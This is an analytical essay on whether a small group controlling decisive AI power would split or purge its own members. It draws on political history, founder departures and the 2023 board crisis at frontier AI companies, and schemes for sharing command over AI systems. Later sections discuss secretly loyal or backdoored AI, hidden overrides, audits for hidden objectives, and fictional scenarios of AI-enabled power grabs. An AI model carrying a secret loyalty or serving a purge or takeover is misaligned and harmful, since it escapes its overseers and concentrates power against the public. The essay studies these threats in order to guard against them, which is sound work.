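Suppose the fictional council of nine shut out the public because the public's values were slightly wrong. The members' values also differ slightly from one another's, so any member could use the same reason to exclude any other. They might not, because people often ignore the implications of their principles, especially inconvenient ones. But a member who already wanted a purge could justify it with a reason her colleagues had accepted before.

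### Replies to the argument

Tolerating small differences in values but not large ones helps prevent schism for a while. Suppose a member tolerates anyone within ten units of her present values, and a colleague starts five units away. If each person's values move one unit a year in a random direction, the two will typically be more than ten units apart after about 38 years. After a hundred years, her own values will typically be ten units from where they started. Insiders who expected AI to keep them alive for centuries would have to take this drift into account.

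A better threshold would exclude only people who would use power to kill or enslave others. This threshold is principled, and it would protect insiders because it wouldn't move as members' tastes changed. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better with such power than a machine indifferent to humans. But most outsiders don't want to kill or enslave anybody, so a group that applied the threshold consistently would have to admit most of them and give up its original reason for keeping them out.

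A group would be unwise to depend on the idea that people would agree if they thought for long enough, which Carlsmith calls a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

People who disagree can also bargain. Suppose each of the nine values a future that she controls alone at 100 and a future that a colleague controls at 10. If they fight and each has a one in nine chance of winning, each can expect 20. If they instead divide the world's resources equally, and value is proportional to resources, each also gets 20, without the losses of a war. A member with a 50 per cent chance of winning would demand half the resources, but she too would do at least as well by bargaining as by fighting.

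Carlsmith notes that people have never all shared the same values, and that they live together partly because checks and balances stop any one of them from becoming a dictator. On this view, the danger comes from concentrated power as well as from differing values. The bargain still faces the commitment problem, because a member whose power grew could demand a new division. It also leaves out anyone with nothing to offer, including most outsiders.

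One of Carlsmith's readers objected that if adding powerful people with different values were bad for those already here, ordinary population growth would be bad too. He doubted that he would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of eight billion, even though his share of the power would be larger in the smaller world. This is a good objection while people gain from one another's work and ideas, but it would be less persuasive to rulers who got both from AI.

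Loyalty doesn't have to depend on identical values, since people stay loyal to friends and relatives whose opinions they dislike. In a study of communes cited by Bader and colleagues, the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki found that the best single predictor of whether someone left was how much love they received from other members. Love is a more encouraging basis for unity than doctrine, but people would find it hard to love a colleague they merely needed.

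### When members cannot leave

In most of these groups, one side could easily end a quarrel by leaving. A few dozen Trotskyists could start a new party with a newspaper and a rented hall, much as unhappy employees of an AI company can start another company. Bader and colleagues took their communes from a directory that listed only nonviolent groups that let members leave.

Leaving a group can still hurt. *Living Between Two Different Worlds* reports that former members of a demanding religious group said they had felt like immigrants who had to learn everything from the beginning. But they could join a wider society that their old group didn't control.

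A member of a group with decisive AI power might have no safe way to leave. If she left her AI systems behind, she would be at the mercy of her former colleagues, who might fear what she knew. If she took them, she would be an armed rival. Either way, the others would have a strong reason to stop her from leaving.

The number of Trotskyist parties is therefore a poor guide to how often a ruling group would split. Its members would put up with many disagreements that would split a small party, because they would lose much more in a split. But when a disagreement became intolerable, the losing side could not simply found a rival group, so it would have to submit or try to remove the others first.

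Giving the minority a say would therefore matter more in a ruling group than in a sect. The group could, like the Church of England, give dissenters an area of their own, perhaps a territory they governed as they liked, protected by the shared AI systems. Dissenters would then have less need to win every argument. This would work only if the systems refused orders from the majority to take the territory back.

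## Splits at frontier AI companies

AI companies are the closest existing parallel to a ruling group. They are led by a few people, often with strong convictions, who believe they are building technology that could decide who holds power. Their quarrels show what such people fall out over. But none of them has decisive AI power, and they have much less to lose than members of a ruling group would. Founders can also leave whenever they like, and many have.

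### Musk and the fear of a dictator

Eleven people founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. By 2017 its leaders had concluded that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money for computing. According to OpenAI, Musk asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive.

Five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Ilya Sutskever, the research director, objected in an email that later became a court exhibit. He wrote that the plan could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence, and that the founders had started OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". He also asked Altman why he cared so much about becoming chief executive.

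Musk then proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. He left in 2018 after failing to persuade the other leaders, according to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. At the time, OpenAI said publicly that he was leaving because Tesla's own AI work might create a conflict of interest.

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that he had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, and that he accused Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, of secretly turning it into a moneymaking business. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages and Altman's removal from the board. In February 2025, Musk also led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, which the board refused.

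After a three-week trial, an advisory jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. She said she had been ready to do so "on the spot", according to Fortune (2026). The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal.

### The founding of Anthropic

According to Contrary Research, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues from OpenAI, where he had been vice president of research and she had been vice president of safety and policy. Dario Amodei said on a podcast in 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

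A group of senior researchers left OpenAI and started a competitor, without anyone having to win a struggle inside the company. Their departure may have made OpenAI's leadership more united for a time, since people who might have opposed Altman from within were now running another company.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had formal authority over the company, including the power to dismiss the chief executive. Investors had no vote, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computing power.

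The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left that year and the others did not replace them. The remaining six were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three directors who did not work for OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. A majority now took four votes instead of five. Sutskever later testified that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman, and had been waiting for a board majority that was not obviously friendly with him. He wrote a 52-page memo for the outside directors. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was a core source of the evidence behind the board's decision, according to court documents described in Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move*.

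On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed him from the board. They also stripped Brockman of the chair, and he resigned the same day. The four said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Murati was interim chief executive until Sunday night, when the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

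Within hours, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone at OpenAI. Murati and Sutskever also signed, and Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

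The board gave in late on 21 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by two new directors. Microsoft soon gained a non-voting observer seat on the board.

According to OpenAI's summary of a law firm's later review, the old board had acted within its discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required his removal. So the board probably had the authority to dismiss him, yet he was reinstated within five days. The board could choose the chief executive but couldn't make anyone work for that person. Employees had no formal say, but they could threaten to leave together, and Microsoft made that threat credible by offering them jobs.

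The letter is a poor measure of how loyal the staff were to Altman. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Once most people had signed, anyone who refused would also have stood out.

Khrushchev survived in a similar way in 1957, when the larger Central Committee backed him. In both cases, people outside the inner group rescued one of its members. This partly supports the claim that broad inclusion protects insiders, at least when the outsiders can withhold something the group needs. But OpenAI's staff backed a particular leader rather than defending a rule, and three other insiders lost their seats because of the same pressure.

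### After Altman's return

Sutskever and Murati, the two executives who had helped to remove Altman and then changed sides, both left OpenAI within a year, Sutskever in May 2024 and Murati in September. Jan Leike, who had led a team with Sutskever on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in the same week as Sutskever and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". The Star's *John Schulman leaves AI startup Anthropic* (2025) reported that Schulman, another founder of OpenAI, had moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. By the end of 2024, only Altman, Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba remained of OpenAI's 11 founders.

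There is little evidence that this was a slow purge of Altman's opponents. Several of the people who left had no known part in his removal, and all of them said they chose to leave.

Explanations of why people left these companies are hard to check. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms, but a polite farewell written before the change is weak evidence that someone left happily.

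### Which founders have stayed

| Company | Founders | Latest count of those remaining | Who left | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2021) | 7 | 7, October 2026 | Nobody | |
| xAI (2023) | 12, including Musk | 1, March 2026 | One in 2024, two in 2025, eight in early 2026 | Health in one case; Musk cited a reorganisation |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | 3 | 2, July 2025 | Daniel Gross, June 2025 | He joined Meta |
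| Thinking Machines Lab (2025) | 6 | At most 2, August 2026 | Andrew Tulloch, October 2025; Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, January 2026; Lilian Weng, July 2026 | Personal reasons (Tulloch); health (Weng) |

**xAI.** Musk founded xAI with 11 other people, and the last two left in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). SpaceX, his rocket company, had bought xAI the month before. Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" (Fortune, 2026). He also said it had to be restructured "to improve speed of execution" (eWeek, *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*), so some of the departures may not have been voluntary.

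xAI is the closest of the four to personal rule, because nobody there could remove Musk. Losing all his co-founders didn't threaten his position, though it may have harmed the company. In August he reportedly told the staff of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that xAI had "fallen behind" (Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*). A leader who can spend $60 billion on new staff has less reason to keep the old ones happy.

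Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Gross and Daniel Levy a month after leaving OpenAI. Gross was its chief executive until he left for Meta, and Sutskever then took over.

Murati built **Thinking Machines Lab** largely with people from OpenAI, who made up 20 of its first 30 or so researchers, according to Contrary Research. OpenAI later rehired several of them. Zoph and Metz returned in January 2026. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) described their return as part of a struggle for scarce talent. Weng said in July that being a co-founder was harming her health and that she wanted a more focused job. OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was coming back, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*. Her explanation may still be true, since a research post can be less stressful than running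 a company.

**Anthropic.** All seven founders were still at Anthropic when it filed to go public in October 2026. If each had independently had a 10 per cent chance of leaving each year, the chance of all seven staying from January 2021 until then would have been about 1.4 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it would have been about 13 per cent. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain why they all stayed, unless founders rarely leave anyway. But their decisions were probably not independent, because each had more reason to stay while the others did and while the company's value kept rising.

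### How Anthropic's founders share control

Anthropic's founders have also arranged to keep control together. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public. Another class consists of a single share with 50.1 per cent of shareholder votes. Founder LLC holds that share, and the seven founders decide how to vote it.

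Dina (2026) writes in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, whom Anthropic also calls a co-founder, has no say in that decision. His exclusion doesn't look like a purge, since he still helps lead the company's experimental arm and Dario Amodei was already counting seven founders in 2024. But it shows that someone can remain at a company, and even keep the title of founder, without belonging to the group that controls it.

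Dina also reports that the seven can name ranked successors in confidence. Secrecy about the succession could protect them, as it protected Mexico's presidents.

Another part of the arrangement might discourage purges. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but it will run the company once enough founders have left. If expelled founders counted as having left and successors did not take their places, every expulsion would bring the survivors closer to losing control. In the expulsion model, by contrast, survivors gain whatever the expelled member had.

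### Comparison with ordinary start-ups

Ordinary start-ups lose founders too. In *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008), the business researcher Noam Wasserman examined 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. When the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive, and fewer than a quarter led their companies to a stock market listing.

By this measure the AI companies look unusually stable. Anthropic, xAI and Thinking Machines Lab have all kept their first chief executives, and Dario Amodei was still in charge when Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Only Safe Superintelligence has lost its first chief executive. But Wasserman found that most founders who gave up the job did so under pressure, often from investors, and AI founders have been able to raise enormous sums without giving investors the power to force them out. For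 example, Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that no one can outvote Anthropic's seven founders.

A founder can also stop being chief executive without leaving, so Wasserman's figures are only a rough comparison for the table. The four companies began with 28 founders and have lost at least 16, including 11 at xAI and five of the 16 at the other three companies. xAI's record has precedents, since four of Facebook's five founders left within about five years. Thinking Machines Lab lost founders unusually quickly, with at least four of six leaving in about 18 months.

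Four companies are too few to show that AI founders are unusually prone to split, but they do show how much outcomes can vary among similar people. Wasserman and Matt Marx found that founding teams of friends or relatives broke up more often than teams of former colleagues. Former OpenAI colleagues founded both Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab. Anthropic kept all its founders for more than five years, while Thinking Machines Lab lost most of its founders, so where they came from can't explain the difference.

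### Why founders leave so easily

Someone who loses an argument at an AI company can usually find another job easily. Schulman worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab within about seven months. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading companies as one tightly connected ecosystem that hires from the same small pool of researchers.

Courts also protect people who leave. xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets after an xAI engineer left, but a judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced him to steal any (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). xAI has appealed (MLex, *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case*, 2026). Also in June, another former xAI engineer, who now heads a think tank, sued the company, claiming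 that it had illegally fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). Musk lost the struggle for OpenAI and then lost in court, but he is still the richest person in the world.

People can leave these companies easily, as they can leave small political parties, and this probably makes the companies split more often and far more gently than a ruling group would. Nobody at the companies commands an army either. The directors who dismissed Altman risked losing their seats but had no reason to fear for their lives, which may explain both why they acted and why they gave in so quickly.

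### Disputes that could recur in a ruling group

The 2017 dispute at OpenAI is easy to imagine within a small group controlling advanced AI. Sutskever objected to a structure that would have let Musk take sole control, whatever Musk said he intended. This commitment problem arose while advanced AI was still hypothetical. It would presumably be harder to settle once the technology existed and nobody could walk away.

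A shared mission also let each side accuse the other of betraying it. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of "stealing a charity". The employees' letter of November 2023 alleged that the directors had called the company's destruction consistent with its mission. People at Anthropic have made similar complaints about their own company. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned in February 2026 and said his team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most" (Semafor, *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’*, 2026). Another researcher quit that September after three years there and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives (Huamani, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

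Some of these people may well be right about the mission. But a broad promise such as "benefit humanity" can threaten a group's stability because it can justify removing almost anyone. Members of a ruling group with an equally broad charter could use it against one another, as the Italian Communists did when each side claimed to be true to the old party.

### When AI does the staff's work

The employees would lose the veto they had in November 2023 well before AI could do all of their work. More than 700 of about 770 signed the letter, leaving fewer than 70 who did not. If AI had allowed those few dozen people to run the company, the directors could have ignored the threat.

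Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. OpenAI rehired Weng to work on self-improving AI too. Researchers at both companies are thus helping to remove the staff leverage that decided the struggle over Altman.

Suppliers would keep their leverage for longer. Microsoft could offer Altman a new start partly because it owned the computers that OpenAI used. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, has offered to help finance it, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November 2026. Even with 50.1 per cent of the votes, the founders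 could not run AI systems on machines that someone else had switched off. A group with decisive AI power would have to control its own hardware or include its suppliers among its insiders.

Two days after his dismissal, Altman returned to OpenAI's offices to negotiate and posted a photograph of himself wearing a visitor's badge. The board had taken away his access, but the employees still wanted to work for him. If AI systems that obeyed the board had been doing the employees' work, taking away his access would have been enough to remove him.

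## Who can give the AI orders: command authority inside the group

Once AI systems do the enforcing, a member's safety depends on who can take away her access to them, who can give them orders, and who can rewrite their standing instructions, including the rule about whose orders they obey. Together these powers make up *command authority*.

A group can guard one of these powers carefully and neglect another. Suppose five members decide on orders by majority vote, but one runs security and can suspend anyone's access. She and one ally could suspend two colleagues and then hold two of the three remaining votes. A member who could rewrite the systems' instructions on her own wouldn't need an ally, because she could tell the systems to obey only her.

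### Five ways to share command

| Arrangement | Who can remove a member | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One commander | The commander | Everyone else depends on his goodwill |
| Majority vote | Any majority that would feel safe afterwards | A majority can gain from a purge |
| Unanimity | Nobody, unless she agrees | One member can block everything |
| Separate AI for each member | Anyone who can win a fight | One member's systems may outgrow the rest |
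| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Nobody, unless the law allows it | Someone has to make and interpret the law |

With one commander, the other members have only the power he lets them have, which is personal rule.

Under majority vote, the systems obey any members who together have more than half the votes. Suppose the five members have 19, 19.5, 20, 20.5 and 21 per cent. The expulsion model of Acemoglu and colleagues predicts that the three weakest, who have 58.5 per cent between them, will expel the other two, because a group of three is stable and a group of five isn't. Each remaining member's share of the wealth would rise from about a fifth to about a third. If each member had exactly one vote, four would expel one and stop there.

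If removing a member requires everyone's consent, including that member's, no subgroup can expel anyone. But if all other decisions also require unanimity, a single member can block any of them. Suppose each of five members independently has an 80 per cent chance of supporting a typical proposal. A majority would approve it 94 per cent of the time, but all five would agree only 33 per cent of the time.

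The group could require unanimity only for removing members and changing the AI's instructions, and decide everything else by majority. But a majority could then effectively remove a colleague with an ordinary order, such as suspending their account for a "security check" that never ends. The unanimity rule would therefore have to cover any order aimed at a member.

The systems' default behaviour when members can't agree also matters. If the systems keep following the last instructions that everyone approved, members who like those instructions have no reason to compromise. If the systems stop, any member can switch off the group's defences by withholding consent.

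Giving each member separate AI systems would make a purge riskier, because the victim could fight back. This protection lasts only while the systems stay roughly equal. Suppose five members start with equally powerful systems. If one member's systems double in power every six months while the others' double every year, his systems will match the other four members' combined after two years. If his double every eleven months, this will take 22 years, which is still a short time for people who expect to rule for centuries.

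AI systems could also refuse unlawful orders from anyone, even all five members together. Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law. It suggests more tentatively that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising. This rule would protect the group's members, who are also citizens, but it would make the group depend on soldiers again.

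Forethought also points out that it isn't clear what AI should do when rival authorities disagree about what the law is, as they probably would during a purge. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of how advanced AI might develop, suggests that military AI could follow its best interpretation of the law or stay out of the dispute (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). If it stayed out, plotters couldn't use it against a colleague, but it also wouldn't defend that colleague from the plotters' human guards.

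### When one member has a hidden override

Each of these arrangements works only if the systems follow the agreed rule. If one member has a hidden override that makes the systems obey him regardless of the rule, he alone is in control, and the others might go on voting for years without noticing.

Forethought describes three ways AI could give one person or a small group an advantage. The systems could openly obey a particular leader (*singular loyalty*), they could obey someone in secret (*secret loyalty*), or a few people could be able to use far more capable systems than everyone else (*exclusive access*).

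If an AI is openly loyal to one member of the group, the other members can see this and object. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, argue that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones need technical solutions. They report that people can already train secret loyalties into openly available models that auditors miss when they can only test the model from outside.

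Kwon and colleagues also mention a deployed frontier model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is weaker evidence because the model's behaviour alone doesn't show that anyone intended it. The definition of a secret loyalty in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* requires that someone deliberately made the model favour a particular person or group and did not disclose it.

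A secret loyalty can be broad, with the AI judging when and how to help, or it can be limited to one fixed action in one situation. Someone trying to take over a country would probably need the broad kind. A narrow one might be enough to purge rivals from a group of five, because the outcome could depend on the AI systems ignoring two members' orders for an hour.

A member might gain exclusive access without tampering with the AI, simply by getting each new model before the others do. Forethought cites an estimate that, once AI fully automates AI research, there is a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months. About three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, so a member four months ahead of her colleagues at that point could have an enormous advantage.

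In one of Forethought's fictional examples, the head of a centralised American AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them make later systems secretly loyal to him, and the armed forces adopt those systems. When he disagrees with the president over a foreign conflict, his robots surround the White House. The president and the generals he defeats were fellow insiders who relied on his technology.

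### Audits, shared access and rules against misuse

Forethought proposes that auditors look for secret loyalties with access to the training data and code as well as the finished model. It cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which teams that could examine the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model didn't.

Its other proposals would spread control more widely:

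- Developers would share their most powerful systems with several independent parties, or at least let those parties monitor how people use them.
- AI systems would refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty.
- A court might be able to veto unlawful orders to autonomous weapons, even if several people had approved them.
- Several independent AI projects would supply the military, so that no single supplier could subvert all its systems.

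Even imperfect audits could help a great deal. Suppose each of five members independently has a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden override. The chance that at least one member has an override is then 41 per cent. If every member is audited with a method that detects 80 per cent of overrides, and none is found, that chance falls to about 10 per cent. This may still be too high for people whose lives depend on it, and a false alarm could start a purge.

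A bigger problem is that these protections, which are meant to stop a small group from seizing a country, depend on outsiders such as independent auditors, legislators and competing companies. A group that had already seized a country would probably have excluded them, so its members would have to audit one another. Forethought warns that if one project is far ahead of all others, its audits of itself would be unreliable, partly because the AI doing the auditing might also have secret loyalties.

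*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes the goal as preserving a model's integrity, meaning that nobody can make unauthorised or secret changes to the model, its training data or the systems that train it. In a ruling group, an authorised change could be just as dangerous, because a majority could openly approve new instructions that favoured its own members.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but argues that many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. The same may be true of purges, since someone who has never had the means to rule alone may never seriously consider it.

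### Running a single national project

A government that put all advanced AI development into one project would face some of these problems before anyone had decisive AI power. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to forbid the training or internal use of a model. The board could make reversible decisions by simple majority but would need a supermajority for potentially irreversible ones.

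One of her models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. This makes it harder for one faction to fill the board, but it depends on an independent Senate.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes making the project much easier to stop than to continue. Any worried member of staff could trigger a short pause, longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the president could halt training alone. A ruling group could use a similar rule for orders against its own members, so that one person could pause such an order but several would have to approve it. A member who kept renewing the pause could effectively veto the order.

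Supermajorities are a less reliable protection against purges. If five members have one vote each and a removal needs three-quarters of the votes, the expulsion model predicts that all five will stay, because any four planning to expel the fifth would know that three of them could then expel the fourth. If a removal needs four-fifths, three of the remaining four could not expel the other, so the four could expel the fifth without putting themselves at risk.

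Hastings-Woodhouse recommends planning for power grabs inside the project, but she treats the broader risk of concentrated power as outside her scope. The board she proposes would judge whether the AI was safe, not which officials should control it. Forethought suggests that the legislature might have to approve anyone's appointment to or removal from the project's top positions, so the project's leaders couldn't expel a colleague on their own. But a group with decisive AI power could ignore the legislature unless the AI systems refused to carry out a removal that the legislature hadn't approved.

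### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a ruling body that resembles the fictional council of nine. In one of their two endings, the leading American company slows down to make its AI safer, and an Oversight Committee controls the country's most advanced AI. The committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president.

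The full committee must approve any change to the AI's written instructions. Its formally approved orders outrank those of any individual leader, and the instructions discourage the AI from helping with unapproved attempts to change the goals of later systems. Every member can read the logs of the others' conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly ask it for help plotting against a colleague.

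During the 2028 election, the committee's members support different candidates, but the shared logs prevent any of them from getting secret campaign advice from the AI. They agree to give both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because a member might otherwise go public. That threat works only because Congress, the courts and the voters can still respond.

It is less clear what would happen if most of the committee wanted to remove the rest. If a majority could approve an order to suspend a member, the committee would be open to the same purges as the group of five. The targeted members would learn of the order from the logs, but that wouldn't protect them.

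Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the committee to eventually either give up its power or end democracy, perhaps after purging some of its own members. They think a split would help outsiders, because the AI wouldn't serve only one side and Congress could have real influence. This seems right if the AI needs the whole committee's approval to act against Congress. If it needs only a majority's approval, the minority in a split could instead lose their seats. Hardliners would therefore have good reason to prefer majority rule.

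Kokotajlo and colleagues stress they are not recommending this ending. They call its assumptions about aligning AI optimistic, and say it also relies on luck and on "virtuous people winning power struggles". They think the main struggle would probably happen in 2028, but they don't describe it. A reader commenting on a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, asked for a story about a power struggle inside a group like the committee.

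### Would the first to gain control purge the rest?

According to one forecast, the first member to gain sole control of loyal AI could remove the others without losing anything. Kokotajlo and colleagues, like Forethought, worry that a new dictator could replace even the people who helped him into power.

But reaching the position this forecast starts from may be dangerous. In *AI 2027*, some people who could take control hold back because they fear betrayal by their allies or the AI. Even if a purge carried no risk, it might also gain the ruler very little, because killing his colleagues after taking away their access would hardly make him safer.

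A more hopeful forecast rests on the view that competition for power does more to make rulers cruel than power itself does. Past rulers never had secure power. They risked death if they lost it, they competed for limited wealth, and their advisers often told them what they wanted to hear. A ruler with loyal AI could be safe, be generous while giving up almost nothing, and get honest advice whenever he asked for it. Most people care at least a little about others, so after decades of safety he might become kinder.

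Stalin's purges are evidence against this, because most of the killing came after he had defeated his rivals. He may still have felt unsafe, though, and no ruler has ever had the security that the argument assumes. The argument is also little comfort if the ruler enjoys cruelty, because feeling safe wouldn't change that.

The same reasoning suggests that a small, cooperative group may be safer than one ruler, because an unusually cruel person would be less likely to gain full control. Suppose each potential ruler has a 5 per cent chance of being someone who would use power cruelly no matter how safe he felt. If five people rule by majority vote, the chance that at least three are cruel in this way is about 0.1 per cent.

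However, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one of the five is cruel. If the group collapses into rule by one person, and cruel people usually win struggles for power, the risk of a cruel ruler could approach that figure. A group that doesn't last could therefore be more dangerous than a single ruler chosen at random.

The hopeful argument also depends on each ruler feeling secure. Members of a group won't feel secure while their colleagues can remove them, even if outsiders pose little threat. They might be especially dangerous to one another in the early years, before they have settled who controls the AI.

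### A secure group with insecure members

Suppose that each year a member of an ordinary junta has a 5 per cent chance of losing her place because outsiders overthrow the regime, and a separate 5 per cent chance of losing it because her colleagues remove her. Her chance of keeping her place for 20 years is about 13 per cent. If AI eliminates the danger from outsiders and nothing else changes, her chance rises to 36 per cent. If AI also makes her colleagues twice as likely to remove her, it falls to 12 per cent.

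In that last case the group is completely safe from outsiders, but she is no safer than she was in the junta, and losing her place would probably be worse.

A member would be much safer if the AI enforced rights for her that the others couldn't change without her consent, but only if she could reliably check that none of them had a hidden override. If new rules needed unanimous approval, the strongest member could block such rights by himself.
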